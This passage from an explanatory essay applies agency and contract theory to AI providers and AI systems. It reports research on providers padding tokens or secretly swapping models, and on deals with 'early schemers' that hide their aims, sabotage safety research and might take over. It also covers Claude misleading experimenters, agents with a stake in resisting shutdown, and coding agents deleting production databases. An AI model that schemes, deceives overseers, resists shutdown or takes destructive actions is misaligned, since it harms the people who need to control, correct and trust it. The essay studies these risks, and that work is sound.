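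A short experiment would also miss the long relationships and large stakes where the theory predicts the largest gains. The Ugandan contracts lasted a season, and the jobs in Lagos lasted a few months. Bankers' bonuses and founders' shares run for years, but researchers studying them have no control group.

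## Do such contracts work on the companies that supply AI agents?

When a customer delegates work to AI, the agent could be the AI provider, the company that sells the service, or the AI system, the model that does the work. The theory applies most directly to the provider, because it has costs to save, profits to lose and assets that a contract can put at risk. Whether an AI system responds to rewards is a separate question.

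The provider's hidden effort is its choice of model and the amount of computation it spends on a task. The customer usually sees only the answer. Suppose the provider in the running example can either use a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time or save 10 by using one that succeeds half the time. The customer then has the same problem as before, and must again offer a bonus of 25 to make the better model worthwhile for the provider.

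Researchers have designed several contracts for this problem and tested them with calculations and simulations, often using data from real models. They have not tested them in trials where a provider stood to gain or lose money.

### Billing by the token

Providers commonly charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so their income doesn't depend on whether the answer is good. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that a provider can earn more by padding its answers, spending too many tokens on easy problems or secretly using a cheaper model.

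A provider can also misreport the number of tokens. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model produces the answer "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens. The provider could bill the same text as a larger number of shorter tokens, and the customer would have no way to check. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can overcharge significantly without raising suspicion, even if it must disclose how the model generated the text. The paper proposes charging by the character instead. That would remove the gain from splitting text into more tokens, but the provider could still gain by writing more or using a cheaper model.

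Customers can't easily tell from the answers alone whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model, according to a study by Will Cai and co-authors cited in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have documented drops in the quality of AI services, but a drop in quality doesn't prove that the provider switched models to save money.

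### Paying for results

If the customer can't see which model the provider uses, it can pay for good answers instead. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, treat such a contract as a statistical test. The customer checks the quality of the output and pays a fixed sum if it passes. The smallest sum that works is

*b*/(1 − *R*),

where *b* is what the provider could save by using the cheaper model and *R* is the sum of the test's two error rates. In the running example, the better model fails 10 percent of the time and the cheaper one passes 50 percent of the time, so *R* is 0.6 and the payment is 10/0.4, or 25. A more accurate test would lower it.

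The customer may not know exactly how much the provider could save. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen also design contracts that work when the customer knows only an upper limit, and in their tests these contracts were only slightly more expensive.

### When checking is expensive

A good test may cost more than it saves. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues give an example in which good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1. Bad work is worthless and costs nothing, and the customer can tell them apart only by paying 1 for an inspection. Good work would yield a surplus of 1 if the customer could observe effort for free, but the inspection uses up all of it.

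The customer could inspect one task in a hundred and promise to pay 100 if the inspected work is good. The expected payment is still 1, and the average cost of inspection falls to 0.01. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because they combine enormous payments with tiny probabilities.

Occasional inspection is more practical when the provider has money of its own. Suppose the provider puts up a bond of 4 and receives a fee of 1. If an inspection finds bad work, the provider loses both, 5 in all, so inspecting one task in five is enough to deter bad work, and the customer keeps 0.8. The customer has to commit to these inspections, because once it expects good work, it would rather save the cost of inspecting.

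The customer can also save money by starting with a cheap check and inspecting further only when the result makes it worthwhile. Saig and colleagues tested this on 805 prompts, where the provider could choose among three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether the answer had more than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer has people judge only the short answers, pays $0.47 for each one they prefer to the reference, and pays $0.03 for each long answer without further inspection. The customer gains $1.00 per task on average, 14 percent more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt its inspections to earlier results. This result depends on the assumption that a preferred answer is worth $2.

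In a second test, on software repairs, the best policy depended on the cost of inspection. When extra tests were cheap, the customer ran them on work that had passed all the initial tests. When they cost more, the customer ran them only on work that had failed all the initial tests, and when they cost more still, it didn't run them at all.

### Choosing the model and the budget

Sreenivas and Larson study a provider that receives a share of the output's value and chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend. Additional tokens improve accuracy by less and less. Each model has a minimum share, τ, below which the provider won't spend any tokens on it. If the provider has only one model, the customer does best by offering it a share equal to the square root of τ.

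When the provider can choose between two models, the customer may have to offer a larger share to get the better one. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to small open language models that answered mathematics questions, and set the token costs themselves. For the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, their figures give a best share of about 14 percent, at which the provider gets 43 percent of the answers right. The provider switches to the larger model only when the share reaches about 37 percent, and it then gets 70 percent right.

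If perfect accuracy is worth 100, the customer keeps about 37 with the smaller model and 45 with the larger, so it should offer the higher share. Total surplus is then about 95 percent of the first-best. Most of the surplus the customer doesn't get goes to the provider as rent, as in the running example.

Sreenivas and Larson also trained algorithms to play both sides. A simple learning algorithm played the provider, trying different models and budgets and coming to favour the profitable ones. After 2,000 rounds, it switched to the larger Llama model at a share of 41 percent, while the predicted share was 37 percent. For most other pairs of models on these questions, the learned switching point was within 10 to 15 percent of the prediction. In one pair, the more capable model was not worth its cost at any share, and the algorithm never used it. A second algorithm, playing the customer, learned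 to offer close to the predicted share.

The experiment shows that a program built to maximise its reward can find the theory's answer by trial and error. It is weaker evidence of how companies would behave, since they may also care about their reputation or have other customers to serve.

### Customers who can leave at any time

Many AI services have no fixed duration. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make contracts fail that would otherwise work. Suppose the customer in the running example pays 25 for each success but leaves after the first one. The provider collects 25 whichever model it uses. The better model costs about 11 more on average before the first success, so the provider uses the cheaper one.

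The same can happen with real models. On the coding tasks that Velasevic and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much. A provider that expected payment for only one success would spend, on average, 2.75 times as much to get it with Opus as with Sonnet.

Paying only if every task succeeds doesn't work either. A customer that leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to spend money on the better model.

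Velasevic and colleagues solve this by basing payment on the whole record up to the time the customer leaves. The customer pays a fixed sum if the record is at least as likely with the better model as with the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. The sum is the largest value of *b*/(1 − *R*) across all the rules the customer might use to decide when to leave, where *b* is now the provider's expected saving up to the customer's departure.

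In the running example, a record of ten tasks passes if at least eight succeed. If both sides knew the contract would last exactly ten tasks, the payment would be about 114. A provider that always used the better model would pass 93 percent of the time and earn a rent of about 6, half the 12.5 that the agent gets when the principal tracks its stake.

However, this contract prevents less shirking. It makes always using the better model at least as profitable as never using it, but it doesn't prevent a provider from switching partway through. A provider that succeeds on its first eight tasks has already passed and can use the cheaper model for the last two, like an agent that shirks near the end of Radner's review. Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts deter some other strategies but not all.

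The contract also minimises the largest payment the customer might owe, which can make short contracts expensive. If the customer may leave at any time within ten tasks, that payment is at least 114, and all of it is owed even if the customer leaves after a single success.

A customer could also exploit bad luck by leaving as soon as the record failed the test. It would then pay nothing at least 27 percent of the time, even if the provider always used the better model. Velasevic and colleagues offer a more lenient test that would reduce this risk. For example, the customer could withhold payment only when the record is more than 20 times as likely with the cheaper model as with the better one. A provider that always used the better model would then go unpaid at most 5 percent of the time, no matter when the customer left, but the payment would have to be larger.

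The customer can hold the provider to a promised success rate without knowing exactly how the models perform, by keeping a running score of the evidence that the provider is falling short. With a well-chosen scoring rule, this works as well as the full test. In another calculation, a contract designed to make a provider choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. These results come from a benchmark of only 50 tasks, and they assume that the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

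### Deferred pay, wealth and control

Velasevic and colleagues' contract is the closest of these to deferred pay, because the provider works through a series of tasks and may lose the whole payment if its record is poor. Velasevic and colleagues assume the customer will pay when it leaves. Without a court able to verify the quality of the work, a large payment would again need escrow or some other safeguard.

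*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) is a more general study that bears on how such contracts could work over several steps. In its model, the principal can review a project halfway. In one example, success is worth 5 to the principal and early effort costs the agent 1.8. The project passes the review 90 percent of the time if the agent makes that effort and never passes otherwise. A project that passes is certain to succeed, and one that fails still has a 10 percent chance of success without further work. The principal keeps about 2.53 on average if she pays only for final success, but 2.75 if she instead pays 2 for passing the review, because the review is better evidence of early effort than the final result. The principal can also stop a project after a bad review, which can help even when the review reveals the project's prospects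 but nothing about the agent's effort.

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that misjudges the effects of its own actions. In their simulations, the principal had to promise such an agent more but ended up paying it less, because the agent overestimated its chances of being paid. A contract may therefore fail to motivate a provider that misjudges how well its own models perform.

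| Contract | When the customer pays | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|
| Saig and colleagues, statistical contracts | After each response | No change |
| Saig and colleagues, adaptive contracts | After one task and any inspection | No change |
| Sreenivas and Larson | After one task | No change |
| Velasevic and colleagues | When it leaves | The customer can leave at any time |
| Zhang and Fang | Halfway, at the end, or both | The customer may be able to stop the work halfway |
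| Yılmaz and colleagues | After every step | No change |

None of these contracts gives the provider more authority as its record improves. They also all rule out payments from the provider to the customer, an assumption that fits a small company better than a large one. In the Llama example, a rich provider could pay the customer about 62 upfront and keep the full value of the output. The customer would then get the whole first-best surplus instead of 45. In practice, the provider might offer damages for poor results rather than an upfront fee.

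The prospect of future sales may already give a provider a stake in the outcome. In the running example, if every failure loses the customer, the provider will use the better model as long as the customer's future business is worth at least 25 to it. Velasevic and colleagues leave such market pressures out of their model.

### Who pays for the harm?

An AI agent with access to a company's accounts or databases can do much more damage than a bad answer, which may cost the customer little more than the fee. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites cases in which coding agents deleted production databases and wiped home directories. It notes that providers often disclaim responsibility for such consequential losses. A large provider could afford to post a bond, but its wealth gives it no reason to be careful if the contract shields it from these losses.

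Smaller companies that build services on other companies' models may be unable to pay for the losses their agents cause. Suppose such a deployer has assets of $100,000, and its agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million. Precautions costing $5,000 a year would halve that chance and prevent an average of $10,000 in losses a year. But the deployer can lose only what it owns, so the precautions would save it an average of only $1,000 a year, and it doesn't take them. It would need assets of at least $500,000 for the precautions to pay for themselves.

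Insurance can fix this if the insurer can check the precautions. A fair premium for full cover would be $20,000 without precautions and $10,000 with them, so the discount would exceed their cost. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the deployer again has no reason to be careful. The deployer is unlikely to choose full cover, since without insurance it expects to lose only $2,000 a year, so its customers or the law would have to require it.

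It may also be unclear who should buy the insurance. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that responsibility can be divided among users, deployers, model providers and the companies that handle payments. An agent's behaviour can also change when its tools or underlying model change, so one company's update may cause a loss that another company is liable for.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making an agent's creator or operator fully liable at first, then shifting toward compulsory insurance and deposits that the agent forfeits if it does harm. It warns that fully liable operators will keep tight control over their agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also proposes insurance.

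Pricing such insurance is difficult because the same product can be nearly harmless in one company and dangerous in another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes setting premiums from records of what agents do in each deployment. In a test on synthetic customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Under a flat price for each product, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial users underpaid by up to $55,000. Real losses may be less predictable than synthetic ones.

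In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow, collateral and insurance. Some of them work for firms in this business. The customer puts the fee in escrow, and the provider receives it only if an evaluator approves the work. If the agent must also handle the customer's money, the customer can pay an underwriter for cover. The underwriter may require the provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits after certain failures. The underwriter then covers the rest of the loss up to an agreed limit.

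In their example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium $0.20 and the collateral $1. A provider that stole the $10 would lose only $3 in fee and collateral, so the arrangement compensates the customer but it doesn't deter theft by itself. The collateral could still deter careless work if taking care costs little.

Hua and colleagues also simulated a version in which the underwriter asks for more collateral when it estimates a higher risk of failure. That estimate can be far too high. Suppose a provider fails 1 percent of the time, and the underwriter misses 10 percent of bad transactions and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. Their formula would put the estimated risk at almost 6 percent. The rule also requires almost no collateral when the estimated risk is low, although a provider may be low-risk only because it has something to lose. The simulation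 can't show whether requiring so little collateral would make providers less careful, because they choose whether to post collateral but not how careful to be.

The proposed standard settles each job separately and returns the collateral when the job succeeds. A small provider could instead leave its fees in escrow as a deposit for later jobs, just as the poor agent in the running example builds up a stake from withheld pay. At $2 per job, five successful jobs that didn't involve customers' money would give the provider a $10 deposit, enough to cover the whole sum in the currency exchange.

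## Can deferred rewards change what an AI system does?

A customer can motivate a company that supplies AI by holding back its fees, but the model itself has no bank account and may not care about money. Deferred pay can influence the model only if good work requires it to give up something it values, if it wants something the principal can withhold, and if it still exists as the same agent when the reward is due. It must also value rewards that arrive late, be able to own or use them, and believe that the principal will deliver them. A human employee usually meets all these conditions. For AI systems, the evidence covers only some of them, and most of it comes from a few small experiments.

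### Training rewards and offered rewards

Developers use rewards to shape AI systems in training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works even if the model has no goal of scoring well and no information about the score. In contrast, a reward offered to a model after training is text in its input, and can change its behaviour only if the model already tends to act on such offers.

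Some of the theory's main obstacles do not arise in training. A score of minus 100 can penalise a model that owns nothing, and a high score for success costs the developer nothing, so there is no limited liability and no agency rent. The developer can also partly set the model's patience, because the training algorithm can credit an early step with a score that arrives only at the end of a long task. The remaining difficulty is measurement, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a model may learn to exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) cites evidence that a model that learns to do this in one setting can begin to misbehave more widely.

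Training is also why models work for users who offer them nothing. As Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out, a chatbot will draft emails without extra reward. Offers matter mainly for behavior that training has failed to produce, such as truthfully disclosing how the model has deceived its developer.

### Promises and threats in prompts

Su tested whether mentioning pay in a prompt improves the work of an already trained model. A DeepSeek model attempted 60 tasks that a program could grade, 15 each in scheduling, table calculations, questions about documents, and planning. It attempted each task once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt warning that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

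Su then repeated both rounds with more resources, for 240 runs in all. A larger Kimi model took over the more valuable tasks, including scheduling, with a bigger reasoning budget. Every task also got an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed.

| Prompt | Resources | Tasks solved, out of 60 | Cost per task (Su's units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Basic | 54 | 0.82 |
| Bonus and threat | Basic | 52 | 0.88 |
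| Neutral | Extra | 60 | 3.96 |
| Bonus and threat | Extra | 60 | 3.71 |

The bonus and threat made no detectable difference (p = 0.62), but this does not show that they have no effect. Results under the two prompts differed by only two tasks, and most of the tasks were so easy that they left little room for improvement. The bonus was also fictitious, so the experiment tested the wording, not a real reward. Su cites earlier research in which emotional wording changed what models wrote, and other work in which giving a model a persona did not reliably improve its performance.

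The extra resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60 to 100 percent. With the neutral prompt, the rise in overall success was statistically significant (p = 0.032; the 0.008 in Su's abstract is for the other prompt). But the resources were not a reward, because neither model had earned them and a different model did the scheduling. The result shows that a stronger model with a second chance does better, at 4.8 times the cost.

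Deferred rewards appear only in Su's theory and in a simulation. The simulated agent builds up tenure over 3,000 tasks, and its future benefits depend on that tenure. Su's full system produces 16.67 in value per unit of cost, compared with 7.09 for a fixed arrangement, but removing tenure from the full system lowers its figure by only 0.1 percent. Su explains that the other rewards were already strong enough to motivate the agent. Su also gave the agent in the full system a built-in preference for effort that the comparison agents lacked. This preference alone would lead it to choose an effort of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than half the average of 0.556 that Su reports. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model would work harder to protect its tenure.

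Su also derives how patient an agent must be for the threat of losing future bonuses to keep it working. Suppose the bonus in the running example is only 20, and the principal stops paying bonuses forever after the first failure. Su's formula gives a minimum discount factor of 0.2, but it assumes that shirking always leads to failure and honest work never does. With the example's success rates, the minimum is 0.4. At that discount factor, keeping the job is worth 12.5 next period, or 5 today, which covers the gap between the bonus of 20 and the 25 the agent needs.

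### What a model will accept

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model would stop misleading experimenters if it could openly object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, objecting also brought a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. According to Transformer, Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering Claude a chance to put its objections to Fish.

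The experiment is evidence that an offer can change what an already trained model does, but not that deferred pay can, because the model did not have to keep working well to earn the donation. If the donation had no effect beyond that of offering a hearing, a threat to withhold it would probably have had none either.

It is hard to say what would make a better reward. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that an AI does not need conscious experience to make a deal, and only has to act as though it can. On this view, an AI "wants" something if the prospect of getting it changes its behaviour. In some anecdotes, Claude uses free computing time to draw fractals. That would be a cheap reward, but the anecdotes do not show that Claude would work harder for the chance to draw more.

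The model's cost of effort is just as uncertain. The provider pays for the computation, and the model loses nothing by using more of it unless it has been trained to be brief or the work would set back one of its own aims. The theory is more useful when the work conflicts with the model's aims, because the model then has a reason to shirk.

### The case for deals with misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a scenario involving a schemer, an AI that hides aims that conflict with its developer's and behaves well until it sees a good opportunity. In 2028, the AI is too weak to take over, so it mostly does what people ask but quietly sabotages safety research. Months later, the company replaces it with a stronger AI, which takes over. The company might have prevented the takeover by paying the first AI to reveal its aims.

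The first AI might have accepted because it could not expect to seize power itself and its successor might have entirely different aims. If it had expected its successors to share its aims, it would have lost little by refusing and waiting for one of them to seize power.

Suppose an AI values future resources in proportion to the share it gets, and expects nothing from its successors. If it has a 1 percent chance of taking everything and thinks people are 50 percent likely to keep a promise, it does better to accept any promised share above 2 percent. If its chance of taking everything were 30 percent, people would have to promise it more than 60 percent. This is why Redwood Research concentrates on early schemers, which it defines as having no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control. An AI that wanted only something modest would accept a smaller share.

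In return, the AI might demonstrate how it deceives people, stop sabotaging research, report security flaws or reveal the signals that its copies use to collude. The people making the offer would need to know that the AI could do these things. Some AIs might claim to be schemers just because schemers were offered payment, so Redwood Research suggests paying only those that really are scheming and can help. The case for deals also depends on early schemers existing, which the article assumes without argument.

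### One agent or many copies

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and most last only as long as a conversation or a task. A deal with one copy may not bind the others. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses deals that would last several years, but Nardo agreed in reply to a reader that current AI systems have nothing like the continuity this requires.

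The effect on incentives depends on what the copies care about. Suppose 1,000 copies share a fund, and a failure by any of them costs the fund 25. If they all want the fund to support the same cause, the copy that fails counts the whole 25 as a loss. If each cares only about its own share, it counts a loss of 0.025 and has almost no reason to work. A shared fund therefore works better for an AI that cares about more than its own payoff.

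Each copy also has to know about the deal. Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of it in later prompts or training the model on documents that describe it, and thinks the second is probably the best option in practice. But a developer could also write such documents about a deal that did not exist, so a careful AI would have reason to doubt them.

Su would instead give each assistant a lasting identity, with its own memory, account and record of past work. This would make deferred rewards possible, but Su acknowledges that it would also give the agent something to lose if it were shut down. If an agent could collect a stake of 250 only by continuing to operate, it could gain up to 250 by preventing its shutdown. Su proposes keeping resets easy and recording each one. A fund that paid out even after the company retired the model would weaken the agent's motive to resist shutdown.

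The effect of a deferred reward also depends on how patient the AI is. Su assumes discount factors of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 rather than measuring them in real models. Redwood Research expects to keep most of an AI's payment in escrow until society is stable and better tools can check what the AI did. If an AI's discount factor were 0.95 a month, a payment due in five years would have to be about 270 to be worth 12.5 today. An AI that cared only about the current conversation would ignore such a payment, though it would also have less reason to plan a takeover.

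### Property rights

An AI cannot own property or enforce a contract in court. It starts out unable to post a bond, like the poorest agent in the theory, and it also has no legal right to what it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems such rights.

Such rights would relax the wealth constraint over time, because an AI could use its first bonus as a bond for later tasks. The rent would remain at the start, because a new AI would have the right to own property but would not yet own any.

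Salib's main argument is about conflict. He told Transformer that an AI with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. He thinks AI systems could hold property and sign contracts whether or not they are conscious, as companies already do.

Nardo doubts that legal rights for AI are desirable, or that courts will have tested them by the time they are needed. One reader of the proposal objected that an AI with rights over itself could refuse to let its developer alter it. An AI could have a right to payment without a right to refuse changes, but the payment would still increase its power. An AI with hostile aims could use its savings to buy computing capacity or hire people to help it.

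### Making a promise the AI can believe

Even an AI that wants the reward may not believe the offer. Developers often test AI systems in invented situations without telling them, and a deal could be another test. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks there is a one in five chance that the principal will pay. The bonus it needs then rises from 25 to 125. Redwood Research notes that people can offer more to make up for the AI's doubt, but that an implausibly generous offer may be even harder to believe.

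Like any principal with a large deferred debt, the developer would also be tempted not to pay. The article proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would donate money for a particular AI, and the trustees would help the AI spend it, as long as the spending was legal and did not endanger humanity. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company that built it. Existing law is not designed for this arrangement, so much would depend on choosing trustees who cared about its purpose.

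In Nardo's scheme, the company signs ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that the AI work for the company, and the company agrees to pay that person if the AI behaves as promised and would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce these promises to the AI, but the people could sue the company if it failed to pay them.

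The AI could reduce its risk of getting nothing by dealing with many people in different countries. If each person is 80 percent likely to keep the promise, the AI can expect 80 percent of the money whether it relies on one person or ten. But its chance of getting nothing falls from 20 percent with one person to about one in ten million with ten who decide independently. Another of Nardo's readers suggested putting the money in escrow and letting the trusted people decide only whether the AI had met the conditions.

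Neither scheme helps if the AI cannot tell whether the contracts are real. Nardo has no clever solution to this, but expects an AI that uses the internet freely to be harder to deceive than one whose developer filters everything it sees. A developer could easily forge an email from a trusted person, but a live video call would be harder to fake. However, an AI with that much freedom is also harder to supervise.

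Developers could also build a reputation for honesty. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, has proposed that AI companies mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate AI systems that they deceive in safety tests. Finnveden also told Transformer that being kind to AI systems seems worthwhile when it takes few resources, even though nobody knows whether they are conscious. If companies had to stop deceiving AI systems altogether, though, they would lose many of their current tests.

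### Deals that finish quickly

Many of these problems shrink if both sides can complete the deal quickly. For example, a researcher could ask a model for a prompt that reliably makes it misbehave, test the prompt, and immediately make an irreversible donation. The model would not need a lasting identity, much patience or any property. Redwood Research also favours immediate payment when an AI can show at once that its behaviour has improved. Such payments could build the trust that longer deals require.

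But such a deal does not use deferred pay. The researcher buys a result that she can check, and afterwards the model has no reward left to lose. She cannot buy months of honest research this way, or a promise not to seize power later, because she cannot verify either when she pays. She would most need to defer part of the reward in those cases.

Paying for confessions can also encourage the behaviour the AI confesses to. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. The company could pay only for what happened before it announced the offer, but AI systems that expected another offer would still have a reason to scheme. Salib adds that a confessing AI may lose its chance to do other things, because the company may retrain it or decide not to release it. The payment would have to cover that loss too.

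### Does agency theory apply to AI at all?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents using the law and economics of agency. He thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and that act at unprecedented speed and scale. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks before anyone checks the first can shirk on all of them before it loses anything. The principal could still reduce its deferred pay afterwards, but dismissing it would come too late. Kolt argues for new technical and legal systems to make agents' activities visible and establish who is liable for harm.

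The economist Robin Hanson has argued that agency theory gives reasons to worry less about AI. He was responding to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence while pursuing goals that differ from people's. Hanson saw this scenario as an agency problem that would require extremely high agency rents, and he thought the economic literature was strong evidence against rents that large.

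Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. In that scenario, AI systems would use the rents to build influence, and most of the harm would come later from how they used that influence. Agency theory can estimate the rent but does not cover what the agent does with the money. This gap matters more if AI systems have property rights, because an AI that can save for a bond can also save for other purposes.

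Another worry is that an AI will do something catastrophic and unforeseen. Most agency models exclude this possibility because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Hanson answered in 2020 that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He argued that anyone who thinks this matters more for AI should either explain why AI is different or build better models. A model could include a disastrous action that the principal had overlooked, but the disaster would then follow almost directly from that assumption. The model would not show how likely principals are to overlook such an action.

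Models in which the agent is much more capable than the principal are also rare. Most of the theory assumes that the principal can enforce the contract, or at least end the relationship. She can use a stake to motivate an AI only while she controls the stake, because an AI strong enough to take it has no reason to work for it.

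## Should authority pass to AI agents in stages?

Handing over authority in stages can help even if the AI system does not respond to rewards. A bad system can do only limited damage while its authority is small, and the principal has time to find out that it is bad. The same reasoning applies to a tool with no goals, such as new accounting software that a bank tries in one branch before installing it everywhere.

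Suppose one AI system in ten has a fault that causes a serious error in 2 percent of its tasks, and the others never make such errors. With full authority, a system without the fault earns the principal 10 per task, and a serious error costs her 20,000. With a tenth of full authority, both figures are a tenth as large. She withdraws the system after its first serious error, but otherwise uses it long enough that a faulty one is bound to make one.

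| Tasks at a tenth of full authority | Expected loss from errors | Expected earnings given up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 75 | 596 | 608 | about 1,203 |
| 200 | 232 | 1,620 | 1,852 |

(The earnings given up are those of sound systems only.)

A trial of about 75 tasks is best. By then, the principal has caught most of the faulty systems, and she would lose more by continuing to hold back the sound ones than she would save by catching the rest.

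In earlier sections, staging gave the agent an incentive to behave well in order to gain or keep authority. That works only if the agent wants authority and knows what gaining or keeping it depends on. Staging can also limit the principal's losses, which requires only that errors come to light in time and do less damage at the early stage. The two uses can conflict, because an agent that wants to reach the next stage has a reason to look good in the present one, which makes its record weaker evidence.

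### Limiting what one decision can cost

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study how far to rely on an AI that may be hostile. A designer decides which patients receive a risky treatment. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient she leaves untreated. The AI either shares her goal or wants the exact opposite. She chooses which facts about the patients to give it, and it reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. Its report must agree with what she already knows, such as the overall share of patients who need treatment.

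Suppose that share is 25 percent, and she gives the AI only one fact, which separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99 percent. A hostile AI can then cause her to mistreat at most 1 percent. It can't persuade her to treat the larger group, because she would do so only if at least half of those patients needed treatment, and she knows far fewer do. A friendly AI can help at most 1 percent. If she lets the AI single out a larger group, the best case gets better and the worst case gets worse by the same amount, until the group reaches 25 percent.

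The AI is harder to contain when about half of all patients need treatment, because a hostile AI could then claim that the need is concentrated in either group, including the larger one.

The model favours a small amount of authority only in some cases. Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment and the designer judges outcomes by a weighted average of the best and worst cases. She should let the AI single out 25 percent of patients if the worst case has a weight below one half, and nobody if it has a higher weight. An intermediate share becomes best if she can also choose facts that might prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove the opposite. With equal weights, she should then let the AI single out about 13 percent. For every 100 patients, she gains about 13 in the best case and loses about 10 in the worst. The loss is smaller because some of the patients a hostile AI picks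 will need the treatment anyway.

The designer makes this decision only once, so she cannot act later on what she learns about the AI. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated interaction to future work. In the earlier example, the principal accepts a low-authority trial only because she can withdraw the system if it fails.

### Some kinds of decision but not all

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when someone should delegate to an AI whose beliefs and values may differ from her own. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she would come to agree with the AI's preferences after learning exactly what it believes and wants. They describe this condition as near-perfect alignment. If it isn't met, there is at least one possible decision that she would expect to lose by delegating.

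Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In their example, the principal will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The AI's estimate will be 60 percent if it is going to rain and 40 percent if it isn't, so the estimate reveals whether it will rain, although the AI itself is unsure. At a price of 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by deciding for herself. If the AI decides, it buys only when rain is coming, and she expects to gain 0.25. At other prices, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself.

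She still disagrees with the AI about some bets. If she knew its estimate was 60 percent, she would be certain of rain and would pay 0.9, while the AI would refuse. She is still willing to delegate because the AI's choices are better than the ones she could make without its information.

The theorem assumes that both sides maximize expected value according to their own beliefs and aims, and that the AI is certain what its beliefs and aims are. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks often don't behave this way. They argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify with an agent that meets these assumptions, it is even harder to justify with an opaque one. Their result suggests extending authority one kind of decision at a time and stopping well short of authority over every decision. Good results on weather bets are little evidence that the AI would agree with the principal about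 hiring or medicine.

### Changing authority as results arrive

A principal can also raise or lower an AI agent's authority continuously. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for organisations with a tested way of making a decision. The organisation takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of its existing method. If the AI recommends putting 80 percent of a fund into shares, the existing method gives 40 percent, and the AI has a weight of a quarter, the fund puts in 50 percent. The AI's weight rises when the evidence improves and falls when uncertainty or the likely damage increases.

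Dixon tested the rule on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI.

| Quality of the AI | Yearly growth, existing method only | Yearly growth, AI only | Yearly growth under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails after a good start | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule works like insurance. With the AI that failed, the fund's largest fall from a peak averaged 12.5 percent under the rule, compared with 34.8 percent under full delegation. With the perfect AI, the rule gave up about two thirds of the extra growth that full delegation would have brought.

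In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, Dixon's rule scored best for three of the four kinds of AI. The scoring favoured it, because the score was the objective that the rule is designed to maximise. On investment performance, it tied for the best average rank with a rule that relied on the AI's stated confidence.

Under Dixon's rule, an AI cannot gain authority merely by declaring itself more confident. But the organisation also uses the AI's probabilities to update its own beliefs, and these affect the measure of risk that holds authority down:

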